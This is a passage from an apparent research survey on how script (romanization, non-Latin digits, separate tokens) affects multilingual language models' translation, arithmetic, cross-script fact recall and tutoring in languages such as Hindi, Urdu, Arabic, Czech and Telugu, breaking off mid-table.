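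Romanizing text reduces translation quality more for some languages than for others. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) romanized sentences with a program and had models translate them into English. They gave higher scores to translations closer in meaning to a human one.

| Language | Llama 3 8B, native script | Llama 3 8B, Latin | Gemma 2 9B, native script | Gemma 2 9B, Latin |
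|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Bulgarian | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Hindi | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Bengali | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Urdu | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.32 |

Scores drop only slightly for Russian and most for Urdu when a program converts the text to Latin letters. This is probably in part because Urdu is written in an abjad, a script that leaves out short vowels. A program that replaces letters one by one can't supply those vowels, but a person typing Urdu in Latin letters would include them. The Urdu scores may therefore understate how well these models understand the Latin-letter Urdu that people type.

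The native script also gave better results in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Urdu Idioms* (2025), a comparison of translations from Urdu in both scripts. The paper attributes the difference to inconsistent spelling, ambiguous sounds and words split into too many tokens, but the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

*Benchmarking Linguistic Adaptation in Comparable-Sized LLMs* (Rimal and Rimal, 2026) tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on romanized Nepali. None could write it at first, but all three could after further training on 9,000 romanized examples, which took less than 27 hours of GPU time in total. The initial failure is only weak evidence about the effect of script, because there was no Devanagari version of the test and the models were given no instructions on how to respond and no worked examples before this training.

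### Hindi and Urdu

Everyday spoken Hindi and Urdu are close enough that linguists often treat them as one language, written in Devanagari for Hindi and the Arabic script for Urdu. But their formal vocabularies differ, with Hindi borrowing more from Sanskrit and Urdu more from Persian and Arabic, so converting a Hindi text into Urdu script doesn't produce natural Urdu. A gap between a model's Hindi and Urdu scores may therefore come from vocabulary rather than script.

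The closest thing to a controlled comparison uses translation-rating programs instead of chat models. *Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages* (2025) describes two such programs, one trained on ratings of translations from English into Hindi and the other on ratings of translations into Urdu. On Urdu translations, the two programs' scores correlated almost equally well with human ratings (0.39 for the Hindi-trained program and 0.40 for the Urdu-trained one). On Hindi translations, the Hindi-trained program had a clearly higher correlation, 0.58 against 0.48.

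If script were a serious barrier, the Hindi-trained program should have struggled with Urdu. But the human ratings of Urdu may have been less reliable, which would limit how well either program could do.

### The same sums in other digits

Numbers allow an even stricter test, because १७२९ in Devanagari and 1,729 are the same number. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) wrote 336 addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems, using four- to eight-digit numbers, in ordinary digits and in 20 other sets of digits. They gave the problems to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. Average accuracy was 66% to 87% lower in the other digits, depending on the model.

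All four models correctly converted all or nearly all of the test numbers from Devanagari, Bengali, Telugu and Tamil digits into ordinary digits. They could also add, but did not reliably add numbers written in these scripts.

Reddy and colleagues used a statistical model to separate the effects of script, tokenization, type of sum and prompt. They left out five rare scripts and Gemini, whose scores were too low. They report results as odds, the number of right answers per wrong one. The last column below shows their estimates as fractions of the odds with ordinary digits.

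| Digits | 1729 | Share of digits in four web-text collections | Odds of a right answer, relative to 0–9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perso-Arabic | ۱۷۲۹ | 12.2% | 0.28 |
| Devanagari | १७२९ | 9.1% | 0.14 |
| Bengali | ১৭২৯ | 1.4% | 0.11 |
| Telugu | ౧౭౨౯ | 0.4% | 0.06 |
| Tamil | ௧௭௨௯ | 0.1% | 0.03 |

If a model got 90% of a set of sums right in ordinary digits (odds of 9 to 1), this estimate would put its accuracy in Devanagari digits at about 55%. The estimate already allows for differences in tokenization. Each extra token per digit lowered the odds of a correct answer by a further 18%.

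In these five sets, the penalty is larger for rarer digits, which suggests that the cause is unfamiliarity. A second experiment, in which Reddy and colleagues kept ordinary digits and changed only the punctuation, also suggests this. Writing 922,436.38 in the Indian style, as 9,22,436.38, cut the odds of a right answer by about three quarters. The style common in continental Europe, 922.436,38, cut them by nine tenths. These losses were as large as those from switching to Perso-Arabic or Bengali digits.

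Naming the script in the prompt made no noticeable difference. Writing the whole prompt in a language that uses those digits helped, and adding a list that matched each digit to its ordinary equivalent helped a little more. By the statistical model's estimate, the best prompt multiplied the odds of success by only 1.8, far too little to make up for the script penalty.

In the experiment, the models had no calculator and were not prompted to reason step by step. Gemini also did badly on ordinary digits with commas, so something about the set-up may have lowered its scores. The results do not show how the models of late 2026 handle such sums.

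MGSM, a translated set of school mathematics problems, uses the digits 0–9 in every language, so its scores don't reveal this weakness. Many Hindi and Telugu texts also use these digits, but Persian texts usually don't. A school that teaches in Persian can avoid most of the risk by using software to replace each Persian digit with its 0–9 equivalent before the text reaches the model.

### Do models organise language by script?

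Karne's Serbian results suggest that a model's internal features depend mostly on meaning. Verma and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They studied Llama and Gemma 2 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and looked for units (single neurons or autoencoder features) that respond mainly to one language. For each language, they compared the units found using native-script text with those found using romanized text. The overlap, calculated as in Karne's study, averaged about 0.11 in the smallest Llama model and 0.25 in the 8-billion-parameter one. Shuffling the words within sentences changed the units far less, leaving an overlap of around 0.60.

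Most of the disagreement probably comes from which features each study counted. Karne counted all active features, including those for topics such as food or weather that occur in every language. Verma and colleagues counted only features that respond mainly to one language, which excluded these. The remaining features likely include many that detect or produce a particular script, and these change when the script does. The low overlap therefore doesn't show that models store the meaning of Hindi twice. Verma and colleagues also write that language-neutral components exist alongside script-specific ones.

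The two studies also used different kinds of text. Serbs write in both scripts, whereas Verma and colleagues used machine-romanized text that models have rarely seen. Unfamiliar text can't be the whole explanation, because the larger models translated romanized Russian almost as well as Cyrillic and the overlap was still low. Model size explains even less, since the two studies cover similar ranges. Applying Verma and colleagues' selection method to Serbian, or Karne's counting method to romanized Hindi, would show how much of the difference is due to the method.

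*The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation consistent with both findings. It studies Llama 3.1 and Aya Expanse models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, mainly in Hindi and Arabic. The models' internal representations of the same sentence in two scripts were similar in the earlier layers and diverged in the later ones, where the model prepares its output. Adding a fixed adjustment to the model's internal activity could switch its answer from Devanagari to Latin letters while largely preserving the meaning.

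They then looked for the components that control the output script, focusing on attention heads, which carry information between tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, they copied the activity of just five heads from a run on Devanagari text into runs on romanized Hindi. All 70 test answers came out in Devanagari. The reverse swap produced Latin letters in 77% of cases. Heads found using Hindi or Arabic also switched the script in most of the other languages tested, including Russian, Urdu and Greek, so they seem to control script in general.

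Latin appears to be the default script. When Gurgurov and colleagues switched off the ten most important heads, 20% of answers to native-script prompts changed to Latin letters, but none changed the other way. When models converted a word from one non-Latin script to another, their late layers often held a Latin spelling before the final output. For instance, a Llama model converting the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari passed through *ka*, *adu* and *va* on the way to *kaduva*. The asymmetry may reflect how much Latin-script text these models were trained on. Switching off the heads did not change the script in the other 80% of cases, so other parts of the model must also help determine it.

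Some errors in Urdu output look like failures of this last step. *Multilingual in Name Only?* (2026) documents Urdu words with Devanagari signs inside them, most often from DeepSeek but also from GPT and Qwen models. DeepSeek also sometimes inserted whole Chinese or Russian words that fitted the meaning of the sentence, such as *yánsù* ("serious"), so its output apparently had the right meaning but in the wrong language and script.

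### Rewriting prompts in Latin letters

Romanizing a prompt might help if Latin is the default script inside a model. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this on six models with up to 7 billion parameters in *Exploring the Role of Transliteration in In-Context Learning for Low-resource Languages*. They gave each model text in the original script, in Latin letters or in both. The figures below are averages over languages with non-Latin scripts.

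| Task and model | Original script | Latin letters | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names, BLOOM 7B | 65.6 | 66.7 | 70.0 |
| Finding names, Llama 2 7B | 66.8 | 67.9 | 66.3 |
| Identifying the topic, BLOOM 7B | 53.5 | 24.3 | 53.2 |
| Identifying the topic, Llama 2 7B | 37.2 | 21.6 | 48.5 |

Writing the text in Latin letters helped all six models find the names of people and places, which often look similar across languages once they are in the same script. But in the topic test shown here, every model did much worse with Latin letters alone. Giving the text in both scripts helped Llama 2, which was trained on little text in most of the original scripts, but not BLOOM 7B, which was trained on more of them.

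These models are very old, and the case for romanizing prompts has weakened as newer models have learned more scripts. Anthropic advises Claude users to submit text in its native script rather than in transliteration, though it gives no figures. Romanizing text during pretraining is a different technique, and its benefits don't carry over to a finished model that has seen little romanized text.

A public service can't expect people who type Hindi in Latin letters to switch keyboards. It could convert their messages to Devanagari before passing them to the model, but a converter will convert some spellings incorrectly, and English words mixed into the message need to stay in Latin letters. Romanization hurts some models' performance much more than others', so the service should first test on real messages whether its model needs the conversion.

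## Facts learned in one script and asked for in another

Suppose someone asks a model in English when a small Serbian monastery was founded. The date appears on Serbian web pages that spell the monastery's name in Cyrillic, but on hardly any English pages. Even if the model learned the date in pretraining, it has to connect the Latin spelling in the question with the Cyrillic spelling in its training text.

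A cross-script question is asked in a different script from the one in which the fact was mostly written down. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, give the example of an English question about a Serbian monastery. They conclude that models fail on such questions mainly because of the difference in script rather than language. Serbian is a fairly easy case because it is also written in Latin script, and some pages about the monastery probably use it. An English question about a temple described only on Telugu pages would be harder.

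### Two collections of local questions

To test this, researchers need facts that appear in a model's training data in one language and hardly at all in others. That data is unpublished, so they again use Wikipedia as a proxy.

For *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) looked for articles that existed in only one of 12 language editions of Wikipedia. For example, Tobias Meister, the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German, had an article only in the German edition. Google's Gemini wrote a question and answer from the opening sentences of each article, and human checkers removed those that were unclear or about general knowledge. The remaining 384 questions exist in all 12 languages, for a total of 4,608. The model has to answer them without documents or a web search.

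Seven of the languages use Latin script, and the others are Hindi, Hebrew, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. None uses Arabic or Cyrillic script.

The transfer score is the share of questions a model answers correctly in the source language that it also answers correctly in another language. Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 65.0%. Its score was 100% from German to Indonesian, which are unrelated but both use Latin script, and 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese. These extremes are based on very few questions, with 16 from the German Wikipedia and 28 from the Portuguese one.

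A transfer score of 65% doesn't mean that the model lost 35% of its knowledge when the language changed. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, point out that the score also falls when a model answers inconsistently. If a model gets every question right half the time in every language, its transfer score is 50%, although no language is at a disadvantage. They therefore asked each question ten times and fitted a line:

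success rate in another language = *m* × success rate in the source language

For OpenAI's open-weight models GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, *m* was about 0.82, so a model that recalled a fact half the time in the source language would recall it about 41% of the time in another. Their transfer scores of 53.5% and 61% suggest a much larger loss.

*MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) has 500 questions for each of 31 languages. Native speakers wrote the questions from heavily visited Wikipedia pages, leaving out topics known all over the world. Translators then translated the English questions into the other 30 languages, and the questions in those languages into English, so researchers can compare, for example, a model's answers to a Bengali question with its answers to the English translation.

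Hupkes and Bogoychev call the difference the mother tongue effect:

mother tongue effect = accuracy in the question's own language − accuracy in English

These models usually do best in English, but they scored lower on local questions asked in English than on the same questions in the local language. The gap averaged 6.1 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 6.4 for Llama 3.1 405B and 3.1 for GPT-4o. Hindi was an exception, as models did better on the Hindi questions when they were asked in English. Answers had to match an accepted answer exactly, so a correct name in an unlisted spelling counted as wrong.

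### Separating script from language

Bandarkar and colleagues gave both sets of questions to five open-weight reasoning models. A low score on Hebrew facts asked for in Hindi could have several causes: the facts may be obscure, the model may be weak in general or read Hindi badly, or it may fail to carry the fact over. They used a regression to separate these:

chance of a right answer = constant + *b*₁ × reading score + *b*₂ × same script + *b*₃ × same family + *b*₄ × same language + model + source language

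The reading score is the model's accuracy, from 0 to 1, on Belebele, a test in 122 languages and varieties. Each Belebele question comes with a passage that contains the answer, so the score measures how well the model understands the question's language without testing what it remembers. "Same script", "same family" and "same language" are each 1 if the question and the source of the fact share that script, family or language, and 0 if not. The last two terms account for differences between models and in question difficulty between languages.

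| Variable | ECLeKTic | MultiLoKo |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | −0.350 | −0.439 |
| Reading score | 0.999 | 0.937 |
| Same script | 0.121 | 0.133 |
| Same language family | not significant | not significant |
| Same language | not significant | not significant |
| Qwen3-235B (compared with Qwen3-30B) | 0.038 | 0.031 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.040 | not significant |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.061 | 0.091 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.119 | 0.065 |
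| Source language (compared with English) | −0.300 to −0.059 | not significant to 0.330 |

If Qwen3-30B has a reading score of 0.9 in both Spanish and Hindi, its estimated chance of correctly answering an ECLeKTic question about a fact from the English Wikipedia is 67% in Spanish (−0.350 + 0.999 × 0.9 + 0.121) and 55% in Hindi (the same sum without the 0.121). The gap is wider if its reading score is lower in Hindi than in Spanish.

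Language family makes no significant difference once the regression controls for script and reading ability. More surprisingly, neither does asking in the language of the source. The model recalled a fact from the German Wikipedia about as easily in Indonesian as in German, provided its reading ability was the same in both languages.

This is good evidence that models transfer facts easily between Latin-script languages, but weaker evidence about scripts in general. In MultiLoKo, every translation is into or out of English, so the only script a language pair can share is Latin. In ECLeKTic, no two languages share a script other than Latin, unless one counts Chinese and Japanese. Neither dataset shows whether models recall a fact learned in Russian more easily in Ukrainian than in Czech.

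Names are another problem. Latin-script languages usually keep the spelling of a foreign name, so a Spanish question may spell a name exactly as the German page does. A translator writing in Hindi has to respell it, and a little-known name may have no agreed Hindi spelling. Bandarkar and colleagues acknowledge that some cross-script questions may therefore be ambiguous or wrong, which would account for part of the 12 to 13 points.

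Script match seems to explain only part of Hindi's disadvantage. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) reports one set of ECLeKTic results in which accuracy was between 39.6% and 47.4% for questions in the seven Latin-script languages, 36.7% in Chinese and 29.7% in Hindi. Some of this gap comes from the test's design, because a question in English shares its script with the source of 197 of the 384 facts, while a question in Hindi does so for only 64. If a script match adds 12 points to accuracy, that difference would account for about 4 of the 13 points between Hindi and the Latin-script average. Weaker ability in Hindi or badly spelled names probably account for much of the rest.

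Resource level seems to matter less than script among these languages. For ECLeKTic facts from high-resource languages, *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) reports that GPT-5's transfer score was 45.3% when the question was in a low-resource language and 45.8% when it was in another high-resource language. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores were 43.7% and 46.8%. But none of the 12 languages has as little text as Yoruba or Telugu.

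### Giving the model the name

If models fail because they can't match the two spellings of a name, supplying the original spelling should help. Bandarkar and colleagues tested this on three of their models by writing the opening words of each model's reasoning, which included the key name in the language of the source, such as a Hebrew name in Hebrew letters. In a control run, they used the same opening words without the name.

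On average, the name raised accuracy by 2.1 points on cross-script questions and by 0.5 points on same-script questions. For Qwen3-235B, cross-script accuracy rose from 26.1% to 28.6% while same-script accuracy stayed at 32.7%, which narrowed the gap from 6.6 points to 4.1. The gap narrowed by only about one point for the other two models, so difficulty matching names explains some of the gap but not most of it.

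Goldman and colleagues found larger gains from stronger hints. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 34.5% of questions correctly in both languages without help, 41.4% when the prompt named the source language, and 47.4% when it also gave the title of the Wikipedia article. But a title can narrow down the answer in ways besides showing how a name is spelled, so this isn't a clean test of name matching.

Bandarkar and colleagues also tried to teach two models to work out the original name themselves. They fine-tuned the models on a few hundred examples of reasoning about what a strangely spelled name might originally have been. One example traces "Dzeelda", in a Hungarian question, to the video game series Zelda. Qwen3-30B's accuracy on ECLeKTic rose from 18.1% to 18.9%, with gains of 1.2 points for questions in non-Latin scripts and 0.7 for those in Latin script. The examples weren't meant to teach the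 tested facts, so the model must have had some knowledge that it wasn't using, although the overall gain is only about 37 of 4,608 questions.

Trying several lines of reasoning seems to recover many more correct answers. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* reports that this raised average accuracy from 38.4% to as much as 59.3%. Many of the missing answers were evidently already in the model, although more attempts also require more computing.

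### Invented facts

None of these experiments can show how often a model saw a fact in each language. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) solved this problem in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* by inventing facts and training their own models. One invented fact is that Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks. Nobody had written about Arqous before, so the model could learn about it only from sentences the researchers added to the training text.

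They proceeded as follows:

1. They made up 2,048 facts and wrote hundreds of short texts about each in English, Arabic and Russian, such as advertisements and forum replies.
2. They divided the facts into 16 groups. Each group appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in one language and 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in the other, so that every combination occurred once.
3. They mixed these texts into ordinary training text, half in English and half in Arabic or Russian, and trained a model from scratch.
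4. They tested the model on new multiple-choice questions about the facts in both languages.

For each language they then estimated how much one more appearance of a fact helped:

accuracy in *A* = *α* + *β*_A × appearances in *A* + *β*_B × appearances in *B*

The equivalence score compares the two effects:

score from *B* to *A* = 100 × *β*_B / *β*_A

The score is 100% if reading a fact in Arabic helps the model answer in English as much as reading it in English does, and 0% if it doesn't help at all.

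In the English–Arabic model with 360 million parameters, a thousand English texts about a fact raised accuracy on English questions by an estimated 49 percentage points (*β*_A = 0.000490), while a thousand Arabic texts raised it by an estimated 0.3 points (*β*_B = 0.00000312). The score from Arabic to English was therefore 100 × 0.00000312 / 0.000490, or 0.64%.

Averaged over both directions, the score was 0.9% for English and Arabic and 1.9% for English and Russian. A model with 7 billion parameters reached 5.9% for English and Arabic. Mixing translated words into the training text raised the small English–Arabic model's score only to 2.2%, and training the model to represent matching passages in similar ways raised it only to 2.5%.

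### Two copies of English

Arabic and English differ in grammar and vocabulary as well as script, so these results don't show which difference causes the problem. Gaber and colleagues therefore replaced Arabic with a second copy of English. The tokenizer split both copies the same way, but each token had a different number in each copy, so the numbers gave the model no sign that *book* in one copy was the same word as *book* in the other.

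The equivalence score was −2.6% in the small model and −1.5% in the large one, which is effectively zero. Each model had learned English twice without linking the two copies. The token premium did not cause this, because both copies needed the same number of tokens. Separate sets of tokens can evidently block the sharing of facts even when grammar, word meaning and subject matter are the same.

A model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, which has 960 numbers in the smaller model. Gaber and colleagues made matching tokens in the two copies share part of this list. Sharing 20% of it raised the score to 8.6%, and sharing 50% raised it to 82.7%. When matching tokens started with identical lists that could then change separately, the score was 78.6%.

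The score also rose sharply, to 59.9%, when the two copies fully shared only the most frequent 2% of tokens. This may partly explain why facts pass so easily between Latin-script languages, which have far more tokens in common than Arabic and English do.

### Mapping Arabic words to English ones

If separate tokens are the obstacle, giving Arabic and English the same tokens should help. Gaber and colleagues used a dictionary to replace each Arabic word with an English one but kept the Arabic word order and grammar. An Arabic sentence meaning "The small boy used a dictionary" became "used the boy the small dictionary". The replacement is reversible, so a program can turn the model's output back into Arabic.

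| Languages and model size | Native script | Words mapped to English |
|---|---|---|
| English and Arabic, 360 million | 0.9% | 12.6% |
| English and Arabic, 7 billion | 5.9% | 12.5% |
| English and Russian, 360 million | 1.9% | 23.3% |

Transliteration did not have this effect. Arabic in Latin letters had an equivalence score of −0.3%, no better than Arabic in its own script. The word كتاب ("book") is transliterated as *ktAb*, which an English-trained tokenizer might split into pieces such as *kt* and *Ab*. These letters also appear in English text, but there they have nothing to do with books. Word mapping turns كتاب into *book*, whose token already has the right meaning.

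A further test supports this explanation. When Gaber and colleagues shuffled the dictionary, so that an Arabic word might become any English word, the score fell from 12.6% to 3.0%. The languages still shared tokens, but the tokens no longer meant the same thing in both. Transliteration could work better for closely related languages, because many of their words look alike in the same script. Romanized Ukrainian, for example, shares many words with Czech.

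Even with mapped words, an Arabic text was worth only 17.9% as much as an English one for answering English questions. For Arabic questions, an English text was worth 7.3% as much as an Arabic one. The remaining gap may come from errors in the dictionary or from differences in grammar. Mapping also made Arabic texts about 30% longer in tokens, and the tokens no longer indicated whether the model was writing Arabic or English. The method is therefore more useful as an experiment than as a way to build an Arabic chatbot.

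The percentages are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the small English–Arabic model runs from −5.5% to 7.4%, so the difference between 0.9% and 5.9% is not good evidence that larger models share more. Accuracy also rises steeply with the first few appearances of a fact and then levels off, which a straight line can't capture. When Gaber and colleagues fitted a curve, the English–Arabic score was 0.15% for the small model and 0.09% for the large one, and word mapping raised these only to 0.49% and 0.28%. They prefer the straight line because its coefficients are easier to separate. Mapping helps under either method, but how much it helps depends heavily on which is right.

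The Arabic training text was a machine translation of English web pages, which may have made it more like English than real Arabic is. The Russian text was not translated and gave similar results, so translation is unlikely to be the main explanation. Model size is a bigger concern, because Qwen3-235B has about 650 times as many parameters as the smaller model, and even the 7-billion-parameter model is small by current standards.

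Karne's results for Serbian suggest that ordinary training can build some links between scripts without shared tokens. The web also contains translations and bilingual pages, whereas Gaber and colleagues kept translations of the same page out of their English–Arabic training text. Separate tokens are therefore a proven cause of poor sharing between scripts in small models and a likely cause in large ones, but nobody has measured how much of the 12 to 13 points they explain.

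### Facts removed from Persian text

In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), Oji, Braun and colleagues removed real facts from training text instead of adding invented ones. They used several methods to remove material about 500 facts, such as where Albert Einstein died, from Persian text. They then used that text to continue training a model that had been trained on English. The model had to fill a gap in a Persian sentence by choosing from five plausible answers, so guessing would score 20%.

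| Persian training text | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|
| None | 26.0% |
| All of it | 46.6% |
| Without sentences naming both the subject and the answer | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence naming the subject | 32.4% |
| Without a similar amount of unrelated text | 47.2% |

Training on all the Persian text raised accuracy by 20.6 points, but training on Persian text that did not mention the subjects raised it by only 6.4. The last row shows that having less text did not in itself lower accuracy. Most of the model's correct answers in Persian therefore came from Persian text, even though it could already give many of the same facts in English.

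Removing every mention of Einstein also removes the Persian spelling of his name, so the model may have failed only because it didn't recognise the name. Oji and colleagues checked this by putting the names back in neutral sentences that revealed no facts. Accuracy fell further, to 28.0%. Seeing the name was evidently not enough, although the repetitive sentences may themselves have lowered accuracy.

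Facts transferred better if their subjects were common in English text. When the model got a fact right in English, it also got it right in Persian 41.5% of the time for internationally known subjects and 25.0% of the time for Persian subjects. Half of the Persian subjects appeared fewer than about 280 times in the English text, compared with about 196,000 times for the internationally known ones. But the 25.0% is based on only about 24 facts, because the model got so few facts about Persian subjects right in English.

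The study shows that little knowledge passed from English to Persian in models with 572 million parameters. It doesn't show that script was the reason, because Persian was the only language tested. Repeating the study with Czech or Indonesian, which use the Latin script as English does, would test whether more knowledge passes between languages that share a script.

### When the document is in the prompt

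Models answer cross-script questions much more accurately when the prompt contains the fact they need. Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the relevant Wikipedia text in its original language and asked the question in another. It answered 94.3% of questions correctly, compared with 34.5% without the text. Most failures on ECLeKTic are therefore failures to recall the fact rather than to understand it in another script.

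*Where's Waldo?* (Ki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same in newer models. The study took recent facts that appeared in a French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali Wikipedia article but not in the English one, and put both articles in the prompt. Five large models, including GPT-5.5, did about equally well whether the question was in English or in the other article's language. Three models with about 8 billion parameters did 12 to 18 points better when the question was in that other language.

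The language of the question also mattered when the articles disagreed. Ki and colleagues changed a detail in the English article, such as a date or a name, so that it contradicted the other article. The models tended to follow whichever article was in the language of the question. Someone asking in Bengali and someone asking in English could therefore get different answers from the same two documents, with no sign that the sources conflict.

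### Why exam scores hardly show the problem

Claude Fable 5.2's Hindi score on Global-MMLU is 99.4% of its English score, while a change of script carries a 12-point penalty on ECLeKTic. The main reason for the difference is that the two tests cover different kinds of facts. Global-MMLU's exam questions are mostly about topics such as photosynthesis or contract law, which appear thousands of times in English training data and often in many other languages too, whereas ECLeKTic excludes such facts by design.

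An average score can hide the problem. Suppose 5% of the questions in an exam depend on a fact that the model learned in only one script. If accuracy on those questions falls by 12 points in another script, the total score falls by only 0.6 points, which is about the size of Fable 5.2's gap in Hindi.

Exams also depend less on recall than questions such as when a monastery was founded, which can't be answered by reasoning. An exam includes the right answer among its options, and a model can reason its way to many answers even if it can't recall the relevant fact.

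Bajpai and colleagues compared 20 models on ECLeKTic, a translated exam, and a corrected version of the school mathematics test MGSM. They found that transfer between languages had clearly improved over time, and they conclude that it is nearly solved on the exam and the mathematics test. The five models in the regression date from 2025 and early 2026 at the latest, so the estimated penalty of 12 to 13 points may well be too high for the strongest models of late 2026.

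When Hupkes and Bogoychev compared questions translated from English with questions written for each language, GPT-4o's accuracy on the two sets differed by up to 22 points within a single language. A school that wants help with local history therefore needs to test the model on that subject, in the language and script its pupils use.

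## Tutoring, feedback and grading in languages other than English

Besides knowing the subject, a tutor has to work out why a pupil's answer is wrong and help the pupil correct it without giving the solution away. Exam scores don't measure these skills. Gupta and colleagues tested models on four teaching tasks in English, Czech, Ukrainian, Arabic, Persian, Hindi and Telugu. The version they published in July 2025, *Are Large Language Models for Education Reliable Across Languages?*, adds German and Mandarin.

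The six models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large and Cohere's Command A. All date from 2024 or early 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the tests on 2026 models. The sizes of the gaps are therefore probably out of date, but newer models may still fail in the same ways, since few newer tests check for these failures.

### Four teaching tasks

Two of the tasks use a collection of multiple-choice mathematics questions in which experts have noted the misconception behind many of the wrong answers. In the misconception task, the model sees a question and a pupil's wrong answer, and must choose the misconception that explains it over three others picked at random from the rest of the collection. For example, if a pupil says that the lowest common multiple of 8 and 4 is 4, the model must choose "confuses factors and multiples" over options such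 as subtracting instead of adding in word problems. The random options often concern a different topic, which makes the task fairly easy.

The feedback task is harder. The collection has a comment for each of a question's four possible answers, and the model has to pick the one meant for the pupil's answer. In one question, six pencils cost £1.50, and a pupil says that three cost 25p. The right comment suggests an error in halving £1.50, and one of the others explains why 75p is correct. Guessing scores 25% on both tasks.

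For tutoring, the model holds a conversation with a weaker model that plays the pupil. In one problem, a baker wants to sell 120 crates of bread in a week. The pupil counts the 20 crates sold at the weekend twice and concludes that the baker is 35 short, when the right answer is 55. The tutor knows this, and the pupil has instructions to keep to the wrong answer unless it gets a good reason to change. The score combines two rates:

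tutoring score = 2 × *s* × *a* / (*s* + *a*)

where *s* is the share of conversations in which the pupil states the right answer, and *a* is the share in which it does so without the tutor having revealed it. GPT-4o's pupils reached the answer in 96.0% of the English conversations, and GPT-4o gave it away in 2.5%, so *a* is 93.5% and the score is 94.7%.

The last task is grading translations. Gupta and colleagues lacked graded pupil translations in some of these languages, so they machine-translated sentences from the language-learning company Duolingo and replaced one word in a copy of each with a random one. The Czech for "It is a kind of tomato" became, roughly, "mother it kind of tomato". The model marks both versions from 1 to 5 and passes if it gives the altered one the lower mark. Random marking would pass 40% of the time. Real pupils' mistakes are usually subtler.

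Each task had 1,000 examples per language, except tutoring, which had 200. Microsoft's Azure Translate produced the non-English versions of the mathematics questions, and Gupta and colleagues found them harder to follow than the originals. But they argue that a translation must have been good enough if even one model does well on the translated task. GPT-4o identified 97.6% of misconceptions in English and at least 94.5% in every other language, so bad translation can't have made many of those questions unanswerable.

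### Results by script

The table shows the six models' average on each task, with instructions in English, and the overall averages that Gupta and colleagues report.

| Language | Script | Misconceptions | Feedback | Tutoring | Grading translations | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 95.5% | 41.3% | 80.7% | – | 70.9% |
| Czech | Latin | 94.6% | 36.8% | 33.3% | 98.4% | 55.3% |
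| Ukrainian | Cyrillic | 94.4% | 35.8% | 75.0% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Arabic | Arabic | 92.2% | 34.9% | 75.4% | 98.5% | 67.4% |
| Persian | Arabic | 92.4% | 34.4% | 69.4% | 95.0% | 66.2% |
| Hindi | Devanagari | 92.4% | 35.5% | 73.6% | 82.6% | 63.1% |
| Telugu | Telugu | 89.9% | 31.2% | 36.6% | 53.0% | 49.7% |

The reported averages leave out translation grading, which has no English version, and count the misconception and feedback tasks twice, once with English instructions and once with translated ones. Averaging the detailed results this way gives exactly the reported figures for English, Hindi and Telugu, but it gives 65.1% for Arabic, 64.3% for Ukrainian and 63.0% for Persian, 2 to 4 points lower than the paper reports. Hindi then ties with Persian instead of trailing it by three points.

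In the reported figures, Ukrainian scores highest of the six languages. The two Arabic-script languages average 66.8%, the two Brahmic-script languages average 56.4%, and Czech, the only one in Latin script, scores 55.3%. German, also in Latin script, does better, averaging 66.8% in the eight-language version, compared with 64.6% for Mandarin, according to the research notes *Per-language accuracy data for Hindi, Mandarin, and Arabic* (2026). German still scores slightly below Arabic, although German's share of crawled web pages is roughly nine times as large.

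The ranking of the six languages changes from task to task, and only Telugu scores poorly on all of them. Czech comes first in spotting misconceptions and in feedback, is within a tenth of a point of first in grading translations, and comes last in tutoring. Hindi is close to Persian on the mathematics tasks but 12 points behind it in grading translations.

Telugu's average score is 21.2 points below English. Gupta and colleagues attribute the low average largely to poor results from Command A, which doesn't officially support Telugu, and Mistral, but the gap is still 15.9 points without those two models. A company's list of supported languages is also an unreliable guide to performance. Mistral's list includes neither Ukrainian nor Czech, and its tutoring scores were 71.5% in Ukrainian and 2.9% in Czech.

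The quality of the test translations may explain part of the Telugu result in translation grading. A program that estimates translation quality on a scale from 0 to 1 gave the unspoiled Telugu translations an average of 0.64 and those in the other languages about 0.8. If the "good" translation is already poor, a fair grader might give both versions the same low mark, and a tie counts as a failure. Ties would also explain how Command A scored 25.2%, below the 40% that random marks would get.

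### The collapse in Czech and Telugu tutoring

The failure is clearer when the two halves of the tutoring score are shown separately. These averages cover five models and exclude Claude, which gave away most answers in every language.

| Language | Pupil reached the answer | Tutor gave it away |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93.0% | 1.1% |
| Arabic | 87.8% | 4.2% |
| Ukrainian | 86.8% | 3.0% |
| Hindi | 86.0% | 4.8% |
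| Persian | 83.0% | 9.9% |
| Czech | 68.0% | 38.5% |
| Telugu | 67.7% | 37.3% |

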